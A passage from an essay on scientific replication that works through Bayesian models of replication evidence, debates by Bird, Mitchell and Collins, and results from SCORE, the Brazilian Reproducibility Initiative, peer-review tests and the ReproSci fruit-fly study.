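These figures are easy to misread because "at least three" includes eight and nine, and ten studies of a true effect at 80% power will usually produce about eight successes. If exactly three of the ten succeed, the seven failures are strong evidence against the claim, and its probability is below 1%. At 20% power, the same result gives the claim a probability of 66%, because weak studies of a real effect usually fail. Readers therefore learn very little from the number of successful replications unless they also know how many attempts failed and how large the studies were. Moonesinghe and colleagues say that replication has to come with full and unselective reporting. Their model also assumes that the studies are independent.

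### When every lab makes the same mistake

Independence is the assumption that does the most work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the method all the labs use produces a positive result whether or not the claim is true, perhaps because of a misleading questionnaire or a contaminated reagent. Otherwise the studies behave as before, with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%. The likelihood ratio of k successes in a row is then:

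$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8^k}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^k}$$

For two successes, the likelihood ratio is 0.712/0.202, or about 3.5, whereas two independent successes would have given 256. A 20% chance of a flaw could also apply to each lab independently, which makes a useful comparison.

| Successes in a row | No flaw | Separate flaws | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 96% | 55% | 26% |
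| 3 | over 99% | 81% | 23% |
| 10 | over 99% | over 99% | 13% |

Replication still works when studies have separate flaws, but it takes longer. When they share a flaw, a second success adds almost nothing, and later ones make the claim less probable, because studies with 80% power should sometimes fail even when the effect is real. Ten straight successes would occur only 11% of the time if the method were sound, but every time if it were flawed, so a perfect record is a sign of the flaw. With perfect power, more successes wouldn't make the claim less probable, but its probability would still have a limit. A false claim would produce unbroken success at least 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.2 = 5. At prior odds of 1 to 10, no number of successes can raise the probability above 33%.

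A failed replication can even raise the probability that an effect is real. In this model, the probability is 26% after two successes alone and 84% after two successes and one failure, because a method that always gave positive results could not have produced the failure. Real flawed methods seldom give a positive result every time, so the increase will be smaller in practice. But the same reasoning explains why a sensible experimenter also runs the procedure where there is no effect to find. If the result is positive there too, the procedure's other successes are weak evidence.

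Ioannidis imagines a whole literature in this condition. No nutrient affects the risk of some cancer, yet published studies link sixty nutrients to it, each apparently raising the risk by 20% to 40%. Those figures would accurately measure only the bias in the field. A reader who counted the studies would find the evidence overwhelming. It's more useful to ask what mistake could have produced all these results, and whether anyone has used a method that would have avoided it.

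### Bad work or long shots?

When a finding fails to replicate, people often suspect the original researchers. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* notes that scholars have largely blamed false positives on "questionable research practices", such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. In *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, the philosopher Alexander Bird (2021) argues that many replications would fail even if every researcher did excellent work.

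Bird imagines a Professor S, who works in a new field with little theory to guide her. One in ten of her hypotheses is true, and her tests give the right answer 95% of the time, so 68% of the hypotheses that pass are true. When colleagues retest her successes, about a third fail, and she looks careless although she has done nothing wrong. Anyone who is shocked by this failure rate has committed the base-rate fallacy by overlooking how few of her hypotheses were true to begin with.

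Bird thinks sciences differ greatly in how good their guesses are. Physicists had strong reasons to expect the Higgs boson before they found it in 2012, because a very well tested theory required it. In the same year, two large trials tested bapineuzumab, an antibody to the protein plaques found in Alzheimer's disease. Researchers disagreed about whether the plaques cause the symptoms, and even if they do, this antibody might not help patients. Social psychologists often get hypotheses by analogy with earlier findings, which may themselves be false. The proposal that standing in a powerful pose makes people bolder was based partly on a finding that smiling increases enjoyment, and that finding later failed a replication too.

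The numbers partly support Bird's explanation. In the field with prior odds of 1 to 10 and a power of 0.8, where nobody cheats or cuts corners, 66.5 of the 130 findings replicate. That is 51%, close to the half that Tyner and colleagues found in the social and behavioural sciences. But a field with worse research practices can produce the same figure. If 31% of its hypotheses are true and its researchers turn a fifth of their would-be negatives into positives, 62% of its findings are true, as in the first field, and careful replicators will confirm 51%. We therefore can't distinguish the two explanations by the replication rate alone. Bird also notes that using failed replications to estimate how many hypotheses were false to begin with would assume the explanation he is trying to support.

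Researchers could provide better evidence by publishing their analysis plans before collecting data and then reporting every result. In the field of honest long shots, this would change nothing, and about half of the positive findings would still fail to replicate. In the badly behaved field, the share of tests with positive results would fall from 43% to 29%, and the share of those positives that replicate would rise from 51% to 71%. This comparison is fair only if researchers keep testing the same sorts of hypotheses, and they may well save their safer ones for registered studies. Bird suggests examining the studies that failed to replicate for signs of bias and poor practice, but in 2021 he thought there wasn't yet enough such evidence to decide.

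Poor practice is certainly common. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, cite a survey which estimated that 78% of psychologists had failed to report everything they measured. A survey can't measure how many false findings this caused, though Bird accepts that it caused some. Both explanations are probably partly right, in proportions that vary by field.

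The two explanations have different remedies. If the problem is that researchers test unlikely hypotheses, a stricter threshold for significance would help. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, a single positive finding in the honest field has a 94% chance of being true, which is nearly as high as the chance for a replicated finding now. The studies would have to be larger to keep their power, however. A stricter threshold would help much less with researchers who keep analysing their data until they reach it.

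They also differ in how much a successful replication can be trusted. If the replicators in the badly behaved field have the same bad habits as the original researchers, a finding that replicates has an 85% chance of being true instead of 96%, even if their errors are independent. McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of research. Replication gradually separates true hypotheses from false ones, but whatever makes first findings unreliable makes replications unreliable too.

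### Can a failed replication teach anything?

The Harvard psychologist Jason Mitchell argued in *On the evidentiary emptiness of failed replications* (2014) that failures to replicate have no meaningful scientific value. Experiments go wrong for many mundane reasons, and he lists several of his own mistakes, including running an analysis on a dozen copies of the same brain scans. He says the most likely explanation of any failure is that somebody made a mistake. Following the published method doesn't prevent this, he argues, because much of an experimenter's skill never gets written down. His laboratory pleads with volunteers not to cough or wiggle a foot in the scanner, but leaves this out of its papers, just as a cookbook doesn't tell readers to pluck the chicken.

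A failed replication is still evidence, even though Mitchell is right that a competent person can fail to find a real effect. Suppose that half of all replicators bungle the experiment so badly that they get a positive result only 5% of the time, whether or not the effect is real, and the rest have 80% power. A true effect then fails to replicate 57.5% of the time and a false one 95% of the time. One failure lowers the probability that a finding is true from 62% to 49%, and five lower it to about 12%. A failure would be no evidence only if replicators were just as likely to succeed with a false effect as with a true one, and then a success would be no evidence either. Mitchell does count a success as evidence, since he says it shows that the effect survived all the usual mishaps. Anyone who would become more confident after a success has to become less confident after a failure. When every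 replicator has 80% power, for example, the 62% is the average of 96% after a success and 25% after a failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

Mitchell also argues that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can restore it. But a significant result in psychology is more like a report of a black swan from an observer who makes such reports 5% of the time when there is none. Mitchell concedes that researchers with enough freedom in their analysis can produce any result, even an obviously false one.

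Earp and Trafimow reply to this kind of scepticism by imagining an admirer of the original researcher who starts at odds of 50 to 1 that a finding is true. Ten labs then fail to replicate it. No single failure is decisive, and Earp and Trafimow give each one a likelihood ratio between 0.5 and 0.8. Together, the ten failures lower the odds to 0.54 to 1, which takes the probability that the finding is true from 98% to 35%. The ratios are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the ten labs didn't all go wrong in the same way.

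Mitchell's point about unwritten skill has real force here, since replicators could all lack the same skill. If there is a 20% chance that no outside laboratory has it, three well-powered failures leave a finding with a 28% chance of being true, instead of less than 2%. Inviting the original researchers to help would deal with this, and the psychologist Simone Schnall has argued that they should take part. Earp and Trafimow see the benefit but worry that someone with a reputation at stake may influence the outcome without meaning to. A reasonable compromise is for the original team to check the procedure in advance and stay away while others collect and analyse the data.

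### How can anyone tell that an experiment worked?

The sociologist Harry Collins used a case from physics to make a more general objection. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that large aluminium bars were vibrating as gravity waves passed through them. Einstein's theory predicts such waves, but according to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, Weber reported detecting them at about a thousand times the expected rate. Six other experiments detected none.

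Collins argued that physicists can't know whether a detector is good without knowing whether it gives the right answer, but they need a good detector to know whether the right answer is "waves" or "no waves". He called this circle the experimenter's regress. In his view, experiments alone can't break it, and scientists settle such disputes partly through reputations, careers and what looks useful for future work. When he asked physicists why they believed one laboratory over another, they mentioned personality, the prestige of the university and even nationality. In a seminar presentation on Collins's chapter, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Tim Elmo Feiten points out that scientists' use of such reasons doesn't show that they had no better ones.

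The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that they did have better ones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their own detectors and registered them, while Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. They exchanged data and computer programs to check one another. When Weber objected to how they analysed their data, they tried his way and still found nothing. An error in Weber's program also created false signals, and he once reported simultaneous events at two detectors from recordings made four hours apart. That last mistake is especially damaging because it means his procedure could find a signal where there was none.

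Calibration breaks Collins's circle by measuring a detector's power without assuming anything about whether gravity waves reach the Earth in detectable amounts. Collins answered that calibration only moves the problem, since physicists have to assume that an artificial pulse resembles a real wave. One physicist did object that a pulse delivered to one end of a bar isn't like a wave acting on the whole bar, but the objection led to another test, in which that physicist tried to calibrate a bar using the gravity of a small rotating one. Some doubt about the resemblance remained, which makes the six failures weaker evidence, but they are still evidence. Collins needs to show that they aren't, and he does so only by asking for proof when a high probability would be enough.

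Collins was right that evidence doesn't persuade people by itself. By his account, no single result was decisive, and opinion turned after one physicist deliberately published a forceful attack, believing that an ordinary negative paper would have "sunk without trace". *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) describes the dispute as both social and evidential, and argues that physicists had good reasons to trust some parties more than others. Some of the considerations Collins collected are evidence. A colleague's record of honest, careful work bears on whether a report is true, just as a friend's reliability about football does, but nationality is almost irrelevant. Collins and Franklin have since come to agree on some of this. Physicists confirmed gravitational waves directly in 2016, long after rejecting Weber's claim to have seen them.

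In psychology it can be harder to say what a proper test is. After Frances Rauscher reported that listening to Mozart improves spatial ability, other teams found no such benefit. Rauscher replied that they had tested the wrong kind of spatial ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes the philosopher Uljana Feest's view that disputes like this can be productive, because they expose unstated assumptions that researchers can then test. That seems right, but people who had believed that Mozart improves spatial ability in general should still believe it less, whether or not the narrower claim holds up.

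### The same method or a different one

A direct replication copies the original study as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication deliberately changes something important, such as the outcome measure. According to the psychologist Stefan Schmidt, whose scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, a team should change only the participants if it wants to rule out a fluke, and should change the measurement or the setting if it suspects a faulty measurement.

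A success by a different method is usually worth more than another by the same method. With a 20% risk of a shared flaw, two successes by the same method gave a probability of 26%. If the second study instead uses a method with its own, unrelated 20% risk, the probability rises to 55%, and a success by a third independent method raises it to 81%. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the example of ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes, which work on different physical principles yet show the same pattern of dots inside certain cells. It would be an absurd coincidence if all of them had produced the same illusion.

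A failed replication should usually change our beliefs less if it used a different method from the original. Suppose the altered experiment has only a 50% chance of detecting the effect even if the original claim is true, because nobody knows whether the new measure suits it. A failure then lowers the probability that the original finding is true from 62% to 46%, whereas a failed direct replication with 80% power would have lowered it to 25%. Defenders can also blame the change of method. Doyen and colleagues, whom Earp and Trafimow quote, said that there is no such thing as a "conceptual failure to replicate". That is a slight exaggeration, but researchers do publish the variations that work and discard the rest as badly designed, so a false finding can collect a long list of apparent confirmations. If ten labs each try a variation and readers hear only that at least one succeeded, that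 news has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 rather than 16.

Some changes to the original method make a replication stricter and give defenders of the finding little to object to. In a well-known experiment, students with stopwatches timed how fast people walked away after exposure to certain words. Doyen's team repeated it with laser beams instead of students and did not get the original result. Earp and Trafimow argue that a better instrument makes such a replication more informative, even though it departs from the original. They would still put direct replication first when the finding itself is in doubt, because there is little point in asking how widely an effect applies before anyone has shown that it exists. Once outsiders have repeated a result, researchers can use other methods to test for errors that a direct replication would repeat, provided they also publish the failures.

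## How often do published findings hold up when repeated?

To estimate how often findings replicate, researchers must repeat many of them without singling out those that look doubtful. In the SCORE project, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, 865 researchers did this across six disciplines. The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Half the papers, and less than half the effect

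Tyner and colleagues began with a random sample of 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018, drawn from 62 prominent journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication and looked for teams with the skills and money to repeat them. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164. The selection was random until this last step, which depended on what the teams could manage. Psychology's share of the sample rose from a quarter to more than a third. Expensive research probably dropped out more often, and nobody knows whether it replicates better or worse.

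Every claim was a positive result that rested on a statistical test. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, sent their plans to independent reviewers, invited an author of the original paper to comment, and then registered the plans before starting. Inviting an original author partly addresses Mitchell's worry about unwritten skill, since that author could point out what the article had left out. For 98 papers the teams collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors hadn't used. The success rates were almost the same, at 48% with new data and 51% with existing data.

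The teams tested 274 claims, and 151 (55.1%) again gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern. Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate is 49.3% if each paper is given equal weight. Replications found no significant effect for about 40% of papers and a significant effect with the opposite pattern for about 10%. The rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure comes from only 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

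The effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues measured them as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.10 for about 1%. Some decline would have occurred even if the original research had been flawless, because SCORE repeated only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to reach statistical significance.

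### Why the criteria disagree

The 49.3% figure depends on one definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A hypothetical pair of studies built from SCORE's medians shows how this can happen. The original finds a correlation of 0.25 with 206 participants, and the replication finds 0.10 with 545.

| The replication succeeds if... | SCORE papers that passed | The imaginary pair |
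|---|---|---|
| both studies combined show a significant effect | 75% | passes |
| it can't rule out an effect that the original had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% | passes |
| the two estimates differ by no more than chance would explain | 51% | passes |
| it is significant by itself, with the same pattern | 49% | passes |
| its estimate lies within the original's 95% confidence interval | 39% | fails |
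| the original's estimate lies within its own 95% confidence interval | 29% | fails |

The most generous criterion combines the replication with the original study, so it counts the original evidence again. If the replication in this example had found a correlation of 0.01, which is practically nothing, the combined result would still have been significant, and the claim would have passed. The strictest criterion requires the original effect to fall within the replication's confidence interval, the range of effects that fit its data reasonably well. That range narrows as a study grows, so a larger replication is more likely to fail an original that was right about the effect but somewhat exaggerated its size. An original can even fail this test because the replication found a stronger effect.

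Tyner and colleagues report that the median of the thirteen rates is 49.3%. Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects that such a median makes no sense because the criteria answer different questions. He would ask only whether the new data support the same claim by the same statistical rule, and whether the two effects differ meaningfully in size. He is right about the median, and his first question is the closest to what most readers want to know. The replicators' own verdicts also nearly always agreed with the significance test. But statistical significance depends on the size of the study as well as on whether the claim is true.

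In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) calculated how well several criteria would perform on studies like SCORE's if the true effects were known. When the true correlation was 0.3 or more in both the original study and the replication, the significance test was almost always correct. When it was 0.1, the replication needed about 2,200 participants to be reliable, and SCORE's median was about 550. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original studies reported. But with 550 participants, the power to detect a correlation of 0.1 is only about 65%, so about a third of real effects of that size would fail to replicate.

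van Aert and colleagues conclude that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle whether a finding has replicated. They recommend estimating the effect from both studies together, using methods that allow for the original's having been selected because it was significant. When they did this with SCORE's data, the combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals. Depending on the method, they could reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs. Those figures are higher than SCORE's success rates partly because they include the original evidence, and partly because combining two studies can reveal a small effect that the replication missed.

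### Do the original data support the claim?

A claim can also fail before anyone collects new data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 of SCORE's papers and could get them for only 24%. Political scientists had made data available for more than half of their papers, and education researchers for about 3%.

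Analysts then tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers, including some whose data they had to rebuild from public sources such as census records. They matched the published numbers exactly for 54% of the papers and at least approximately, usually within 15%, for 74%. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 91% of papers were at least approximately reproducible when the authors had shared both their data and their code, but only 38% were when analysts had to rebuild the dataset. So many of the failures probably reflect missing instructions rather than false claims, since a checker who has to guess which records the authors excluded will often guess wrong. This is still bad for readers, because critics can't find mistakes in data they haven't seen.

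*Robustness* is a harder test, because there is often more than one sensible way to analyse the same data. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Balazs Aczel and 490 co-authors took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts test it independently, each choosing their own method. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction.

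The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's measures of repeatability and credibility are only weakly related, so knowing that a paper passed one of the three kinds of check does little to help predict whether it will pass another.

### Laboratory biology

Two earlier projects found low replication rates. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported repeating 100 psychology studies. They judged that 39 had replicated, and the average effect was about half the original size. A cancer biology project that reported in 2021 repeated experiments that had originally found an effect, and 39% of them gave a significant result in the same direction. However, the project finished only about a quarter of the replications it had planned.

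The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative documented in unusual detail what goes wrong when laboratories repeat each other's work. Its organisers searched Brazilian biomedical papers from 1998 to 2017 for experiments that used one of three common methods: a colour test for living cells, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. They chose 20 experiments for each method and assigned each one to three laboratories, which didn't see the original results until they had finished.

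The laboratories completed 143 of the 180 replications. A committee that didn't know the outcomes then reviewed their methods and ruled out 53. Some laboratories had strayed too far from the protocol or used too few samples. Others had counted repeated measurements of the same cells as independent observations. This left 90 valid replications of 45 experiments.

When the organisers pooled the replications, 9 of the 45 experiments (20%) again showed a significant effect in the same direction. The rate was 44% by the most generous criterion, under which an experiment counted as replicated if the original effect fell within the range predicted from the replications. The median difference between treated and untreated groups fell from 80% in the original experiments to 8% in the replications.

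The errors that the project's committee noticed don't explain the low success rate, because the replications it rejected succeeded about as often as those it accepted. The committee did reject more than a third of them, which suggests, as Mitchell could point out, that competent laboratories bungle experiments quite often. Low statistical power explains some of the low rate. Measurements varied more in the replications than in the original papers, especially for gene activity, so many replications had less power than planned. Among experiments with adequate power, the success rate was between 26% and 38%, depending on the criterion.

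The organisers also compared several replications of the same experiment with each other. The replications disagreed a good deal, but they differed more from the original than from one another. This suggests part of the problem lies in the published papers, where selective reporting and small samples can exaggerate effects. The results don't show that most of the papers' main conclusions were wrong, because the organisers always repeated the first significant comparison in an article, which was sometimes only a preliminary experiment or a low dose.

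### Have reforms helped?

The findings retested in the SCORE and Brazilian projects all date from 2018 or earlier. Since then, many social science journals have tightened their rules on sharing data and code, and some now check that results are reproducible before publishing them. The Center for Open Science thinks these reforms might have made newer findings more repeatable. SCORE's own evidence is inconclusive, since authors shared data more often in the later years of the sample but replication success showed no clear trend between 2009 and 2018.

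The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, has since looked at newer work. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles published in that leading psychology journal in 2024 and 2025. Starting from the final datasets, the teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles and partly reproduced another 33%. Starting from the raw data, they fully reproduced only 28% and couldn't reproduce 37% at all. Most of the problems arose before the final analysis, in steps such as cleaning the data and deciding which participants to exclude.

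The final datasets were fully available for 75% of these articles, while only 24% of SCORE's papers had any data available from their authors. One reform-minded journal isn't a fair comparison with a sample of 62, but a gap this large probably reflects a real change in habits. There is no comparable sign that the analyses have become more accurate. SCORE's analysts precisely reproduced 77% of papers when they had both data and code, more than the 58% here, although the two projects used different protocols.

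These teams reanalysed old data, which can't show whether the effects are real. Testing that requires repeating recent studies with new participants. *What's the next frontier for improving psychological research?* describes one such effort, Transparent Replications, which randomly selects newly published articles from five influential journals, including *Science* and *Nature*. We can conclude that reforms have made research easier to check, but we can't yet tell whether they have made it more often right, because there aren't enough replications of this kind to compare with SCORE's.

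### A default prior for a single finding

SCORE's 49% is the probability that a replication succeeds, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. If real effects are mostly as small as 0.10, and the replications detect about 65% of them, a 49% success rate implies that roughly 75% of the claims had the direction right. But some successes were probably accidents. About 10% of papers produced a significant result with the opposite pattern, far more than chance would produce if the true effects were exactly zero. If the false claims were equally likely to come out significant in either direction, about 10 of the 49 percentage points were luck, which leaves 39 for true claims that replicated. If the replications detected 65% of the true claims, about 60% of all the claims were true. However, real effects are probably larger than 0.10 in general, since that median includes the false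 claims. If the replications detected nearly all the real effects, only about 40% of the claims were true.

Readers can therefore reasonably start with about 50% confidence that a single positive finding in a prominent social science journal reflects a real effect in the stated direction. The published size of the effect deserves much less confidence, and anyone who has to rely on it should probably cut it by at least half. The researchers' explanation of the effect also deserves less confidence, because the original study and its replication can share a flaw that leads both teams to misinterpret their results.

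For a single experiment in laboratory biology, the Brazilian and cancer projects suggest a chance of replication closer to 30% or 40%. That estimate is less certain because the samples were small and many of the replications ran into trouble. In any of these fields, a reader who knows more about a particular finding should adjust the default estimate, especially since people can forecast fairly well which findings will replicate.

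These priors don't apply to physics, chemistry or human genetics, because none of the projects sampled those fields and their standards of evidence can be very different. In Ioannidis's hypothetical search for schizophrenia genes, a result that just reached the usual 5% threshold had only about a 0.1% chance of being real. Geneticists now normally require a result that chance would produce less than five times in 100 million. With the same prior odds of about 1 to 10,000 and the same 60% power, passing that threshold has a likelihood ratio of 12 million, which raises the odds that the variant is real to 1,200 to 1. The level of distrust that suits social psychology would be badly wrong here, although biased data could still spoil the result and keeping the power at 60% takes a far larger sample.

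The figures are also a poor guide to how reliable textbooks are. Journals mostly publish new claims, which researchers test because they don't yet know the answer. No leading psychology journal would publish a study just to report that people forget things over time. Textbook claims have usually been through years of further work, in which other researchers repeated them, built on them or dropped them. If a finding has a 50% chance of being true, one independent replication with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate raises that chance to 94% if it succeeds and lowers it to 17% if it fails. A textbook that includes only the findings that survive such testing can be highly reliable even if half of the findings its authors started from were false. Textbook authors don't always wait that long, and a striking study that nobody has repeated is only as likely to be true as any other single finding,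 even when it appears in a textbook.

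## How much checking do scientists do, and does it change minds?

The norm of organised scepticism is only as useful as the testing it leads to. The first test is peer review, in which a journal sends the manuscript to a few specialists before publication.

### What reviewers catch

Medical journals have measured how well peer review works by planting mistakes in papers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it out for review. The 221 reviewers who replied noticed two of the eight on average. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent papers containing nine major errors each to 607 of the same journal's reviewers.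 The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, and training made little difference to how they did on later ones.

If a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given error (2.6 out of 9), two reviewers working independently will both miss it half the time, and three will all miss it 36% of the time. The real miss rates are probably higher for subtle errors, since reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

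On the other hand, a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may not bother to list the rest. Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, sent 203 reviewers a fictitious paper containing ten major errors. Of these reviewers, 117 recommended rejecting it, although about two thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that its conclusions did not follow from its results. So peer review stops some bad papers, but a reader can't assume that a published paper is free of serious mistakes. These tests are also fairly old and come from clinical medicine, so other fields may do better or worse.

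### How rare are replications?

After publication, the most direct check is to repeat the study, and researchers seldom do. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) counted 63 replications among 2,516 papers from 2019 to 2025, or 2.5%. Among nearly 85,000 articles in the 100 highest-impact psychology journals from 2010 to 2021, only 0.2% had a direct replication as a main contribution. An earlier count put the share of replications in education research at 0.13%. *Establishing ground truth in the traumatic brain injury literature* searched 57,210 papers for words such as "replicate" and found them in 550. Most of those 550 fitted neither of its two categories of replication work.

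Searches like these miss many replications. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* examined 1,224 psychology articles from before 2012 without first filtering them through a database search. In nearly 20% of them, the authors described replication as an aim, said they had duplicated earlier methods or said they were re-examining earlier findings. Database searches miss over 80% of such articles because databases hold few details about each one. But this definition is generous, because it seems to include a team that reuses an old procedure to study something new, which is a weaker check than an outsider testing whether a result is real.

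The share of papers that are replications also differs from the share of findings that somebody has replicated, because researchers concentrate on findings they care about. In *Assessing the Rate of Replication in Economics*, Berry, Coffman and colleagues (2017) tracked 70 empirical papers that the *American Economic Review* published in 2010. For 29% of them, at least one later paper had partly replicated the result, and 60% had received a replication, a robustness test or an extension. Even in one of the leading economics journals, then, 40% of the papers had received none of these within about seven years. A reader of an ordinary paper in an ordinary journal can reasonably assume that no outsider has repeated the study.

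### The fate of 1,006 claims about flies

Counts of replications leave out the checking that scientists do in the course of other work. Lemaitre and colleagues (2025), in *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability*, tried to include it for one small field, research on fruit fly immunity. Their project, ReproSci, extracted 1,006 major claims from 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011. Two researchers then searched the other literature for evidence about each claim. They counted a claim as verified if its conclusion held up, even if nobody had repeated the original experiment.

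| Status of the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 610 | 61% |
| Partly verified | 75 | 7% |
| Conflicting evidence | 12 | 1% |
| Challenged | 69 | 7% |
| Never tested | 240 | 24% |

Independent laboratories had confirmed 92% of the verified claims, a much better record than SCORE found in the social sciences. Lemaitre and colleagues credit the power of fruit-fly genetics and the field's habit of sharing materials.

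The table includes results from experiments that ReproSci arranged itself. Before these, 285 claims had never been tested. Several laboratories tested 45 of them, usually by a different method from the original, and 38 failed. That 84% failure rate is easy to misuse because the team had picked 31 of the 45 for looking suspicious in light of other findings, and all 31 failed. It had picked the other 14 because they were easy to test, and 7 of those failed.

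The 31 failures suggest that specialists can tell which claims in their field are weak, although people who already doubt a claim may also be quicker to accept that it has failed. We can learn almost nothing from them about a typical untested claim. The 14 easy-to-test claims are a better guide, but with so few, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 77%. They may not be typical either. An easy-to-test claim may have gone more than a decade without a published test because people tried, failed and didn't publish the result.

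Lemaitre and colleagues estimate that about 14% of the claims would fail if somebody tested them all. This assumes that all 22 untested claims that clash with current knowledge would fail, that half of the 107 they couldn't classify would fail, and that the 111 that fit current knowledge are sound. If half of those 111 would also fail, the figure rises to 20%. Either way, most of the field's claims were right, and errors were much more common among those nobody had checked.

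One of the paper's reviewers raised a more serious doubt. Before ReproSci ran its own experiments, 634 claims already had a clear verdict in the literature, and 95% of those verdicts were favourable. The claims may really have been that good, but the rate could also be high because researchers find what they expect to find, or publish confirmations more readily than contradictions. Testing a random sample of the verified claims would help to settle the matter, but nobody has done so. Lemaitre replied that most of them are solid, and that laboratories routinely confirm many of the older ones. Lemaitre co-authored 44 of the 400 papers and so has an interest in the answer, but the team put every verdict online, invited the field to object, and changed three verdicts in response.

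The project also compared claims by journal and institution. In *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 12.9% of claims were challenged, compared with 5.8% in low-impact journals. But the first figure represents eight of 62 claims, and the difference could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for authors and universities. The finding about universities is stronger. Laboratories at the world's top 50 universities had 15.8% of their claims challenged, compared with 3.9% for institutions outside the rankings, a group that includes major research bodies such as France's CNRS. That gap persisted in nearly every analysis, including one that excluded untested claims.

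Prominent claims attract more scrutiny, so we can't yet conclude that famous universities do worse work. ReproSci added to that scrutiny by choosing 26 of the 31 suspicious claims it tested from prestigious journals, and it overturned more than half of all the challenged claims itself. The safest inference is that an untested finding doesn't deserve more trust because it comes from a famous journal or university.

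### Checking by use

Most of the confirmations in ReproSci were probably by-products of other work. A biologist who reads that a certain gene switches on a fly's defences may breed flies without it to study a later step in the chain. If the claim is false, that experiment tends to go wrong. For example, a widely cited 1997 paper reported that a gene called *18-wheeler* helps flies respond to bacteria. A follow-up study in 2002 found that flies without the gene develop badly, but that it has no direct role in immunity.

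Financial stakes also motivate checking. Before starting projects on cancer and blood diseases, the drug company Amgen checked 53 breakthrough papers. *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) reports that only six held up, even though Amgen's scientists sometimes worked side by side with the original researchers.

This kind of checking takes little extra work and falls mostly on the claims that matter to other scientists. But a failure is hard to interpret. Suppose a project that relies on a claim succeeds 60% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A team that starts out 50% confident in the claim and fails should lower its confidence to about 30%, so the cause could still plausibly be a bad batch of reagents. If three teams fail independently, their combined results lower the probability to about 7%. But if none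 of them publishes, each team stays at about 30% and everyone else stays at 50%.

Something like this seems to have happened with the flies. Many of the 31 suspicious claims were doubted because researchers had told each other privately that they couldn't reproduce the results. An insider would have known to avoid those claims, but an outsider reading the journals would have found nothing against them.

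A claim can also go unchecked simply because nobody needs to use it. One screening study identified five genes that seemed to help activate an immune pathway. Later studies confirmed the roles of two. When ReproSci made flies that lacked the other three, it found that the pathway didn't strictly require any of them.

Many citations don't mean that a claim has been checked, because authors often cite a paper for background without relying on it. The article proposing that an enzyme called Duox kills microbes in flies has more than 600 citations, but ReproSci classed the claim as challenged. A false claim can also survive heavy use if everyone who uses it repeats the original flaw. Early experiments with a commercial preparation suggested that a bacterial molecule called LPS triggers one of the fly's immune pathways. Researchers didn't discover that a different molecule was responsible until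 they used highly purified ingredients.

Checking by use should work best where the next experiment depends on the claim, as in genetics or chemistry, and worst where people mainly use claims to interpret the world or give advice. If a psychologist's theory of leadership is false, a manager who follows it will rarely see anything go wrong, and if something does, there will be many other possible explanations.

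### Do scientists stop citing what failed?

Checking is useful to outsiders only if scientists respond to the results. Researchers usually measure this by counting a study's citations before and after a failed replication, and their findings seem to conflict.

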